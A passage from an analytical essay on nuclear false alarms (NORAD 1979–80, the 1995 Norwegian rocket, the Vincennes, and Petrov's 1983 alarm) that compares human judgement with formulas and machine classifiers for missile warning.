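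Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off in response to the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also went on higher alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increased alert for nuclear forces. He had access to the military's records, but he was also defending his own department. The disagreement matters a good deal for judging how dangerous the alarm was.

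### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to keep its lines to them open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, explains that a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own screens looked normal while those at other command posts showed missiles.

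The first sign of the problem came on 28 May 1980, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents. For a few seconds, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles and a backup command centre's showed 9,000, but nobody called a conference.

On 3 June, at about 2.25 am in Washington, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty officer had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards a display showed 220 land-based missiles as already landed.

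Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The staff gave three reasons: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. NORAD assessed the information as false at 2.40, but at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls that explanation far too generous. The higher conference triggered precautions of its own, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later and stayed up for several hours.

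Three days later NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. The conference lasted a couple of minutes, but Strategic Air Command waited another 13 before ending its alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machinery had failed and "the human part correctly evaluated it". The 2023 reconstruction reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a human in the loop guarantees very little, because officers with direct access to sensor data still gave so much weight to a display of random numbers. Both conclusions are partly right. The officers reached the correct judgement quickly, but their instructions required them to act before then and kept the alarm going afterwards. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of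 an attack. After June, his orders under most conditions were to compare NORAD's report with the sensors first.

A well-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may actually describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report some 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Odom called a third time to cancel the alarm, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. The National Security Archive quotes this as an account of the 1979 alarm, but the sequence fits June 1980 better, when displays in the middle of the night showed 200 missiles and then about 2,000 more.

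### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a large research rocket from its coast. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the rocket looked on Russian radars like the start of an American nuclear attack, and that President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response.

The radar had worked correctly and detected a real rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the officers watching the radar. A lone missile from that direction could have been fired from a submarine to disable Russian radars and communications before a larger strike. Officers followed the rocket for several minutes, until they could tell from its course that it would not land in Russia.

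The evidence is thin for the common claim that this case was the closest the world has come to nuclear war since the Cold War. Much of it comes from Yeltsin's account of his own part in the event, and there is no public minute-by-minute record like the American ones to check his account against. The case does show that people are not always better than machines at supplying context, because the most useful context was a letter from Norway that people failed to pass on.

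### The USS Vincennes, July 1988

The Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a system that combines radar and computers to track aircraft and direct missiles. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

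The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian route and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship had also picked up a military identification code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once some of the crew believed they were tracking a fighter, they seem to have read the later data to fit that belief. Navy investigators blamed stress and an unconscious distortion of the evidence. The crew radioed several warnings, and when the airliner did not reply, its silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

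In 1979 and 1980, people dismissed false alarms that machines had produced. On the Vincennes, however, the crew themselves raised the false alarm, despite having data that should have prevented it. Nobody stopped them, although the captain of a nearby American frigate had decided that the aircraft was not a threat.

The machine was partly at fault, because its large screens did not show altitude and an operator had to read successive numbers from a small display to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A program that printed "climbing" beside the track might have prevented the mistake. But it would be risky to generalise from this case, because in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 the machine's classification was wrong. The Vincennes was also under fire, while the officers who handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were at peace and had good reason to think an attack unlikely,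 so their calm may not show how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

### How often warnings needed checking

Duty officers hold a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference adds senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in the president. Hart and Goldwater published counts of these conferences for the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980.

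| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

In most of these cases, nobody judged that an attack was under way. Officers held routine conferences for harmless events and when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. The monthly rate of routine conferences nearly tripled in 1980. Hart and Goldwater do not explain the rise, which could reflect changes to the sensors as easily as more frequent scares. The 147 conferences on possible threats are a better measure of how often officers had to make a real assessment, which was roughly twice a week.

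The table leaves out most computer and communications faults. NORAD told the senators that these happened perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980. The number of threat assessment conferences is also uncertain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, GAO, lists five because it includes the alarm of 6 June. But a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says officers handled the alarm at a lower level than a threat assessment conference, so Hart and Goldwater's figure of four is probably right.

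Figures for the whole period from 1977 to 1984 appear in later writing about nuclear risk, but usually without the definitions needed to interpret them. Counting every missile display conference as a false alarm would greatly exaggerate the danger. The problem did continue after 1980, however. The National Security Archive cites the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that warning failures continued but did not lead to alert measures.

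### What ended the alarms

The table below adds lesser-known American alarms to the main cases. The times are not strictly comparable, because some run until NORAD reached its verdict and others until all precautions ended.

| Date | What caused the alarm | What ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | No second radar confirmed it, and the predicted impact time passed | Minutes |
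| 9 November 1979 | Test data on the live display | Satellites and radars showed nothing | 6–8 minutes |
| 5 March 1980 | Software took a simulated target for a real one | Routine procedure during a known test | Not published |
| 6 March 1980 | A switch in the wrong position | Routine procedure during a known test | Not published |
| 14–15 March 1980 | Soviet training launches | Further tracking | 5 minutes |
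| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense | 33 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | Sensors showed nothing, and staff knew about the fault | 17 minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | Research rocket | Further tracking | Several minutes |

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers identified the false alarms mainly by checking other sensors. In January 1995, as in the Kurile case, the launch was real, and the officers needed only a little more time to see where it was heading.

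Personal judgement mattered most on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call to include Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided not to, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. This departure from procedure was sensible, but it only avoided disturbing three senior people and did not prevent a war.

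A false alarm shows that human judgement prevented nuclear war only if leaders came close to launching and a person stopped them by using judgement that a machine or a fixed procedure would not have supplied. The American cases meet neither condition, although people often claim that human judgement has repeatedly saved the world from nuclear war. No computer had the authority to launch missiles, and none of these alarms reached a missile attack conference. A simple program that compared NORAD's messages with the raw sensor data could have flagged the errors of November 1979 and June 1980 within a minute. The Soviet alarm of 1983, when one officer had much less evidence to work with, supports the claim best. The moon echoes of 1960 are weaker support, since the missing impact predictions already gave NORAD staff a good reason to dismiss them.

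But it is easy to design the right program after the event. Before June 1980 the engineers had not foreseen that NORAD might send out missile counts that its own staff could not see. The officers recognised the false alarm anyway, because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. This ability to recognise errors that nobody has described in advance is the strongest point in favour of people in the American record, and it is also worth testing in an AI system.

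### Where people caused the alarm

GAO blamed the 1979 alarm on errors in procedure, and newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. Staff were testing software on NORAD's main computers, and the simulated attack somehow crossed over to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure, and he was not sure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. But people had chosen to test on the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for a separate test facility.

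Brown assured Carter that this kind of incident could not happen again, because nobody would be allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Within four months, test data had entered the system as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, software at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, someone set a switch the wrong way at a satellite ground station in Australia. According to the Joint Chiefs' memorandum, the operator there was at fault, but according to a Pentagon memorandum in the same file, Buckley, in Colorado, had given the wrong order.

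Brown's safeguard partly worked. Test data still got into the system during the second test, but users had 72 hours' notice and an open telephone line, so they recognised the mistake immediately and no forces reacted.

The chip's failure was a mechanical fault, but it caused an alarm only because designers had given a routine line check the same format as an attack warning. On 6 June staff knowingly risked bringing the fault back. The record is therefore hard to divide into human errors and machine errors. If a program replaced the officer who assesses warnings, most of the people who caused these alarms would remain involved, including the designers, testers and budget officials.

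### What the record cannot show

The record contains no real attack, so it can't show how often people or machines would miss one. American officers considered 147 possible threats in 18 months and correctly judged that none was an attack on North America. A program that always output "no attack" would have done equally well. The officers may have been excellent at telling real attacks from false alarms, may have required very strong evidence before calling anything an attack, or may simply have known that all the previous alarms had been false.

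Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had decided the data were wrong, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Experience with false alarms might make a real attack harder to handle. The conference on 6 June was much shorter than the one on 3 June, presumably in part because everyone expected another false alarm. They were right, but an attacker would also want them to expect one.

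The record is also selective, because if a false alarm had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Historians can expect to find no fatal error even if the risk was high, which makes the people who judged past alarms look more reliable than they may have been. The effect is probably only partial, because historians would survive some nuclear wars, but nobody knows what share of wars that would be.

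Secrecy also affects the record, because officials seldom publish routine dismissals and dramatic alarms are more likely to leak. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until a declassified memorandum mentioned it decades later. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced new records on alarms from 1977 to 1980, more than 40 years after they occurred. Recent alarms are also hard to count. *Nuclear False Alarms*, by Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, describes a warning at Ramstein air base in Germany during a Russian missile exercise. It says that such alarms are common but that their frequency is hard to know.

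Because routine false alarms are missing from the record, the average alarm looks more dangerous than it was. The missing fatal cases make the history as a whole look safer than it was. We have no reason to think these two biases cancel out.

### How much near misses reveal

Near misses are still useful evidence because people survive to record them, even when an alarm goes a long way towards war. If alarms often got past the early checks, there should be many records of alarms that were stopped only at the last moment. Hart and Goldwater instead counted 147 possible threats, only four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

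A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose that half of all threat assessment conferences led to a missile attack conference, and that one in ten missile attack conferences led to war. The chance that four threat assessment conferences in a row would not lead to a missile attack conference is about 6 per cent. If only one in 20 did, the chance would be about 81 per cent. The record therefore favours the safer system by about 13 to one.

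Excluding every possible history in which one of the four alarms ends in war, to allow for the missing fatal cases, lowers the ratio only to about 11 to one. It doesn't fall further because, even in the more dangerous system, most alarms that reached the president would have stopped there, and someone would have recorded them.

This is useful evidence about how far alarms usually go, but four cases are too few to settle much. A 6 per cent chance is too high to rule out the dangerous system by the usual 5 per cent standard. The record also can't show how often a missile attack conference would end in war, because no such conference was held. All four conferences took place when the United States and the Soviet Union were not in a direct military confrontation, so alarms could go further much more often in a crisis than they did in those 18 months.

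## Gut judgement and analysed sensor data

People who want officers to keep judging nuclear warnings often cite Stanislav Petrov, who correctly dismissed a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 and later attributed his decision to a gut feeling. But much of that feeling consisted of reasons he could list afterwards, and psychologists have decades of evidence that formulas usually do at least as well as experts who weigh such reasons in their heads. This evidence may not apply to nuclear warning, because there are no past attacks to use in training experts or developing formulas.

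### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Soviet ground radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of American missiles. The military had just added satellites to extend this to perhaps 30, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. The satellite system, Oko, entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019). Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was deputy head of the department that worked on the system's algorithms. He told the journalist Anna Libak that he was standing in for a friend as duty officer that night and had written the instructions for the technical staff himself (Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*).

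Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The system then reported four more launches, the display changed to "missile strike", and his crew were close to panic.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had often watched American test launches, which appeared on the monitors as a bright, growing, funnel-shaped trail. This time there was no trail, and the operators who watched for missiles separately from the computer told him they had seen none. Before midnight he had noticed that the line between day and night ran across the United States, and thought the sudden change of light might disrupt the satellite's calculations. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

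Petrov's own interviews contradict the many accounts that say he kept the alarm to himself. The next command post had received the alarm automatically, and when he phoned, the officer there said he could see it too and told him to do his job. Petrov then reported a false alarm. How quickly he did so is uncertain. Lebedev's *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (2004) reports that Yuri Votintsev, the general in charge of Soviet missile defence, said it took about a minute, while WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) puts it at five. Lebedev's article is almost certainly wrong to say that Petrov had a red button that would have started a counter-strike, since Libak describes the "start" button as a blinking warning that a missile had been launched.

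The satellite had probably picked up sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line drawn from it to Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, would have pointed straight at the sun when the alarm went off. High clouds there could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the equinox the same angle made this kind of reflection possible. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different direction.

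### How sure he was

Petrov told three interviewers that he had been 50-50, but he gave them different reasons for his decision. In TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), based on a 2015 interview, he says he didn't want to be responsible for a third world war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he says he had no time to think about that and had to decide how far to trust the computer.

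Petrov's interview with Lebedev, eleven years earlier, may reconcile the two. He said there that he thought about the responsibility every time he came on duty and had resolved not to start a world war, but that during the alarm he had time only for work. So he may have decided before the siren sounded how much evidence he would demand. But all of these interviews took place at least 20 years after the event, and by then journalists had asked him the same questions many times.

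### What his superiors would have done

The BBC writes that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, disagrees, saying in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information". Alerts went up automatically through several command centres, and Petrov could neither order nor prevent a launch. If the leadership had believed the alarm, it would first have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. It would have given the launch order only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders would have waited for radar confirmation.

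The opposing case rests on the mood in Moscow. *Skepticism*, a page on a website that honours Petrov, quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who thought the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Three weeks before Petrov's false alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, saw a danger that Soviet leaders would decide to attack first.

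Podvig and Dvorkin have the better evidence, because they describe what the procedures required, while Blair and Kalugin describe how frightened the people in charge were. Frightened leaders can ignore procedures, but these leaders would have had only a few minutes to do so before the radars could show that nothing was coming. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, Soviet forces might well have gone on alert, which would have been dangerous in 1983, but the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is much harder to support.

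Sources disagree about how far the warning travelled. Russia Matters says the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, which Forden and colleagues think is possible. But *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on GlobalSecurity.org, says that the main warning centre never passed a false warning to the posts it was supposed to notify.

### The gut feeling as evidence

Bayes' rule can reconstruct Petrov's reasoning, using invented figures. Suppose the satellite alarm alone put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that only 1 per cent of real attacks would show just a few missiles, compared with 50 per cent of false alarms. Seeing five missiles then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. The odds fall to 0.02 to 1, a probability of about 2 per cent.

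The missing trail further lowers the probability of a real attack. If the operators would fail to see a trail in 20 per cent of real attacks and 90 per cent of false alarms, and if this does not depend on the number of missiles, the probability drops to about 0.4 per cent. A strong feeling that the alarm was false would have roughly matched this calculation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 1 per cent of real attacks would look small at first. Soviet officers had learned that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but a large attack might begin with a few, or a satellite might see only some of them. If the figure were 10 per cent, a warning of five missiles would lower the probability of a real attack only to about 17 per cent. An enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks could also send a small one first, perhaps to destroy command posts.

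Petrov's other reasons vary a good deal in strength, and some of them are not about the evidence at all.

| Petrov's reason | What it affects | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | Evidence | A lot, if a real attack would be massive |
| No visible trail | Evidence | Less if poor light could have hidden one |
| No confirmation from ground radar | Evidence | Almost nothing in the first minutes |
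| New system with known flaws | How much the alarm itself is worth | May already be in the 50 per cent |
| The Americans were not suicidal | Base rate | May already be in the 50 per cent |
| The alarm passed every check | Evidence | Unclear |
| He didn't want to start a world war | Threshold | Nothing, as evidence |

The radars could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon, well after launch. In the first few minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the lack of radar confirmation, which several accounts treat as important, had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ten minutes later, it would have been excellent evidence that there was no attack.

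An alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and Petrov told the BBC that he grew suspicious because this one had passed them all. His suspicion makes sense only if a real launch, seen in such awkward light, would probably have failed a few; otherwise, passing every check is a reason to believe the alarm.

Reluctance to cause a war raises the threshold for reporting an attack, because it makes a false alarm count as worse, but it doesn't change the estimated probability of an attack. If Petrov still thought the odds were 50-50 after weighing all the evidence, dismissing the alarm was right only if a false alarm was worse than a miss. That is plausible, since Soviet forces could expect to retaliate even after an attack. If he put the probability at 2 per cent, dismissing the alarm was right unless a miss was more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

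Taken literally, Petrov's resolution never to be responsible for a world war sets an infinitely high threshold, which would lead him to dismiss every alarm, real or false. A single correct dismissal can't show whether he was good at telling real attacks from false alarms or just very hard to convince. His stated reasons suggest that he could tell them apart to some extent, but they are his own account, given after he learned that he was right.

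These reasons explain most of his gut feeling. The rest probably came from his experience of watching real launches, which could have made something look wrong to him before he could say what it was.

### The evidence against intuition

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways of making predictions from the same facts. In clinical prediction an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines them. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending, and found almost none in which the experts predicted better than the formula.

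*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the two did about equally well in the other 65. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The experts' level of experience made little difference. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, perhaps because vivid impressions distracted them from duller facts that predicted better.

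A formula's main advantage is that it always produces the same answer from the same facts. An expert may give the first reason that comes to mind too much weight on one day and too little on the next. An officer woken by a siren, with a crew close to panic, seems unlikely to weigh seven reasons consistently.

But the researchers in these studies knew how the past cases had turned out, and could usually choose the formulas' weights accordingly. There are no past attacks from which to choose weights for missile counts and missing trails, so someone has to choose them by judgement, as in the calculation above. Writing the formula down beforehand would still make it consistent and let colleagues argue openly about the 1 per cent, but it wouldn't make that figure correct. An average advantage of 10 per cent is also small compared with the uncertainty in such a figure.

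### When experts can trust a feeling

Intuition works in some jobs. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without consciously comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists explored their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns that point to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback quick and clear enough to learn those patterns. An expert's confidence doesn't show that either condition holds.

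Officers get too little feedback to become reliable at recognising a nuclear attack. They can learn what false alarms look like, at least when someone tells them the cause, but none has ever reported an attack and found out that it was real. Secrecy limits the feedback further. Petrov told Libak that, as far as he knew, nothing like his alarm had happened before outside exercises. If the GlobalSecurity.org list is right, the Soviet warning system had produced at least six false or misleading warnings since 1978, including one caused by a test simulator and two by radio noise from the sun. Petrov apparently hadn't heard of any of them.

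Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional can have real expertise in some parts of a job and none in others. Petrov had seen many launches on those monitors and could find out what each one was, so his sense that this one looked wrong meets both conditions fairly well. His belief that the Americans would not attack with five missiles came from briefings and common sense, and he had never been able to test it. Of the four tasks of missile warning, his intuition was better founded for identifying a launch than for assessing a threat.

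*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* gives the opacity of AI as a reason to doubt its assessments. Gut feelings are opaque too. Petrov's superiors could ask him for his reasons, which is useful, but people are often wrong about why they believe something.

### Rare targets and tired observers

Petrov correctly dismissed a false alarm, so his case can't show how well people recognise a real attack. Laboratory research on rare targets gives some reason for concern that they might miss one.

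Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects, a task similar to checking luggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when the same tools appeared in only 1 per cent of the pictures.

In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity had raised the volunteers' threshold for reporting a target without making them worse at telling a tool from other objects. This is partly the right response. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, someone who sees a target in one of every 100 pictures should demand evidence 99 times as strong as someone who sees one in every second picture. But a luggage screener has good reason to treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm, and the volunteers found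 it hard to lower their threshold even when the experimenters tried to make them. A short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped.

Time on duty also matters, and Petrov's shift was 12 hours long. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) grew out of concern that wartime radar operators were missing submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

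These results apply most directly to someone who has to search for the target. In missile warning, machines now do most of the searching, and a siren alerts even a tired officer. The bigger worry is the threshold, because an officer whose alarms have all been false may need overwhelming evidence to believe the next one. Frequent exercises with simulated attacks might correct this, as the practice bursts did in the laboratory. The exercises would have to be isolated from the live system, because in November 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's live warning system and appeared to be a real attack.

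### Broken legs

Meehl thought that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. For example, a formula might give a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his habits. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The researchers who built the formula had no reason to include something so rare, but a person sees at once that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

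Nuclear warning has many possible "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the computer lacks. An officer may know that a technician changed a cable this morning, or that the enemy's leader is visiting the country supposedly under attack. In 1960 and 1980, people used such information when their computers didn't have it. A system that lets nobody act on these facts will eventually make an obvious mistake.

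However, this exception is narrower than it looks. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost conclusive. Most reasons for overruling a formula are much weaker, and an expert who is free to overrule it will find many of them. The disappointing results with interviews suggest that people often treat a merely interesting detail as if it were a broken leg.

Petrov's main reason, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, doesn't really qualify as a broken leg. The computer had already counted the missiles, and a programmer could have added the expected number in a line of code. Instead, the display went from "launch" to "missile strike" as the launches added up. That would have been reasonable if the five reports had been independent, but they all came from one satellite observing the same sunlit region. The line between day and night was closer to a true broken leg, though engineers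 later found ways to deal with sunlight as well.

### Orlando's argument for departing from procedure

The political scientist Nathan Orlando goes further than Meehl. In a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, summarised by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, he argues that people have repeatedly prevented nuclear war by following common sense instead of their instructions. He draws on the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, for whom deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider. Orlando thinks doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like defects in a decision-maker, and that an AI system without them would follow its procedure even when it led to disaster. He also doubts that AI can cope with new situations, because a small departure from the expected pattern can confuse it and it doesn't understand causes. He accepts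 AI for analysing data and intelligence but not for deciding to launch.

Orlando's two historical examples are too weak to support this argument. In the first, the moon alarm of 1960, NORAD's staff could dismiss the alarm through normal use of the system because impact predictions were missing. In the second, Orlando writes that procedure required Petrov to report the attack, that his superiors would almost certainly have launched, and that he did nothing. By his own account, Petrov did report, and Podvig and Dvorkin reject the claim about his superiors.

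Sources disagree about whether Petrov broke the rules. The BBC calls his decision a breach of instructions and says that he had to go by the computer's readings. But Forden and colleagues say that his centre existed to validate satellite warnings, and Lebedev says that declaring an alarm false was one of the two choices his instructions gave him. If they are right, Petrov was doing his job when he judged the alarm false. Votintsev called his actions correct, and the official reprimand was for gaps in the logbook.

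Orlando's list also leaves out departures from procedure that went badly, such as skipping a safeguard during a test and sending simulated missiles to a live display. When someone ignores a procedure and turns out to be right, the story becomes famous. A fair count would include both kinds of departure, along with the false alarms that ended because people followed procedure, which the American record suggests was how they usually ended. Petrov himself didn't draw Orlando's lesson. According to TIME, he most wanted people to understand that human error is inevitable.

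The argument about time is better, though it doesn't clearly favour people, since faster software could also give leaders more time. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) accepts this but adds that more people worry about the algorithms' errors. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz propose "default-to-delay", in which warning systems slow down automatically when their inputs look abnormal. They see this as building Petrov's instinct into the design. The proposal shows that caution need not come from a person, though an attacker might try to exploit the delay by making a real attack look abnormal.

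Orlando illustrates his worry about new situations with ChatGPT-4, which dates from 2023, and systems have improved a great deal since. The worry still applies to any program that encounters a kind of event nobody prepared it for. Oko's computer encountered such an event in 1983 and rated its answer as highly reliable.

### Whether a machine would have reached the same answer

The clearest evidence for Orlando's view is that the machine in use at the time wrongly reported an attack. But it had much less information than Petrov, with no estimate of how large an attack would be and apparently no way to use the visual operators' reports. A simple program with those two inputs and the invented likelihood ratios above would have put the chance of an attack below 1 per cent.

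The difficulty is getting the knowledge into the program beforehand. Petrov was as well placed as anyone to do this, since he worked on Oko's algorithms and wrote its instructions. Yet the doubts he had within minutes of the alarm were not in the software. They may have seemed too obvious to write down, or nobody may have thought to ask. Engineers rewrote the program after the alarm, when they knew what to fix. As in June 1980, the best argument for keeping a person involved is that they may know something relevant that nobody thought to specify, which takes no special power of intuition.

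A language model might narrow that gap, since it can apply general knowledge about war to a case nobody programmed it for. Asking one about the 1983 alarm would prove little, because its training data almost certainly includes what happened and how it ended. Experiments that put people in Petrov's position avoid part of that problem by changing the details.

More context doesn't always help, either. From 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to report any sign that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was also a British agent, said he never met a colleague who believed an attack was coming, but that they all reported signs of one because they had been ordered to. A person or a program that took those reports at face value might have started from a 90 per cent chance of attack. Seeing only five missiles would then have lowered that to about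 15 per cent, still low but much more worrying than 2 per cent. Petrov may have judged better because he didn't have this intelligence.

### Whether another officer would have done the same

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) suggests that an officer who simply trusted the system might have brought about a nuclear war. Petrov made a similar point about his colleagues to the BBC, saying that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. Nine years earlier, he had told Libak that it was hard to know whether they would have acted differently.

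Some other Soviet officers might have agreed with Petrov. They had heard repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and the visual operators had seen nothing. The officer at the next command post, who had the same alarm in front of him, told Petrov to take it easy. But few officers would have known Oko's weaknesses as well as Petrov, who was one of its engineers. He was on that shift only because he had replaced a friend.

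Petrov's case reflects well on human judgement in general if any competent officer would have dismissed the alarm. If only he would have, the Soviet Union was lucky that he was on duty. Suppose half the officers qualified for his post would have confirmed the attack. The human false alarm rate for this kind of event would then have been 50 per cent, and a simple rule requiring confirmation from a second sensor would have done better.

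## Machine classifiers that have never seen an attack

Any program that judges warnings needs likelihood ratios. For Petrov's five missiles and missing trail, these could only be guesses. A trained classifier, an AI that learns its rules from labelled examples, can replace about half of the guesswork with data. Satellites record harmless events every day, so engineers can measure how often those events produce a given signal. They have to simulate a large nuclear attack to estimate how often one would produce the same signal.

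### Real launches and simulated attacks

Real launches are common. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that the American missile warning unit tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reports more than 11,000 missile launches in the war in Ukraine alone. The Russian defence ministry counted over 1,300 missile and space launches between January and early October 2025, according to the Russian site www1.ru (2025). A program can learn from such records what rocket exhaust looks like through cloud, how a known type of missile accelerates and how often sunlight sets off a sensor.

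The records even include mass attacks. On 13 April 2024 Iran launched about 300 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones at Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. The magazine's *‘Even Better’* reports that American crews used what they learned to build new training scenarios before Iran's second barrage that October. But a nuclear attack on the United States would probably involve longer-range missiles, submarine launches and perhaps an attempt to blind the satellites first.

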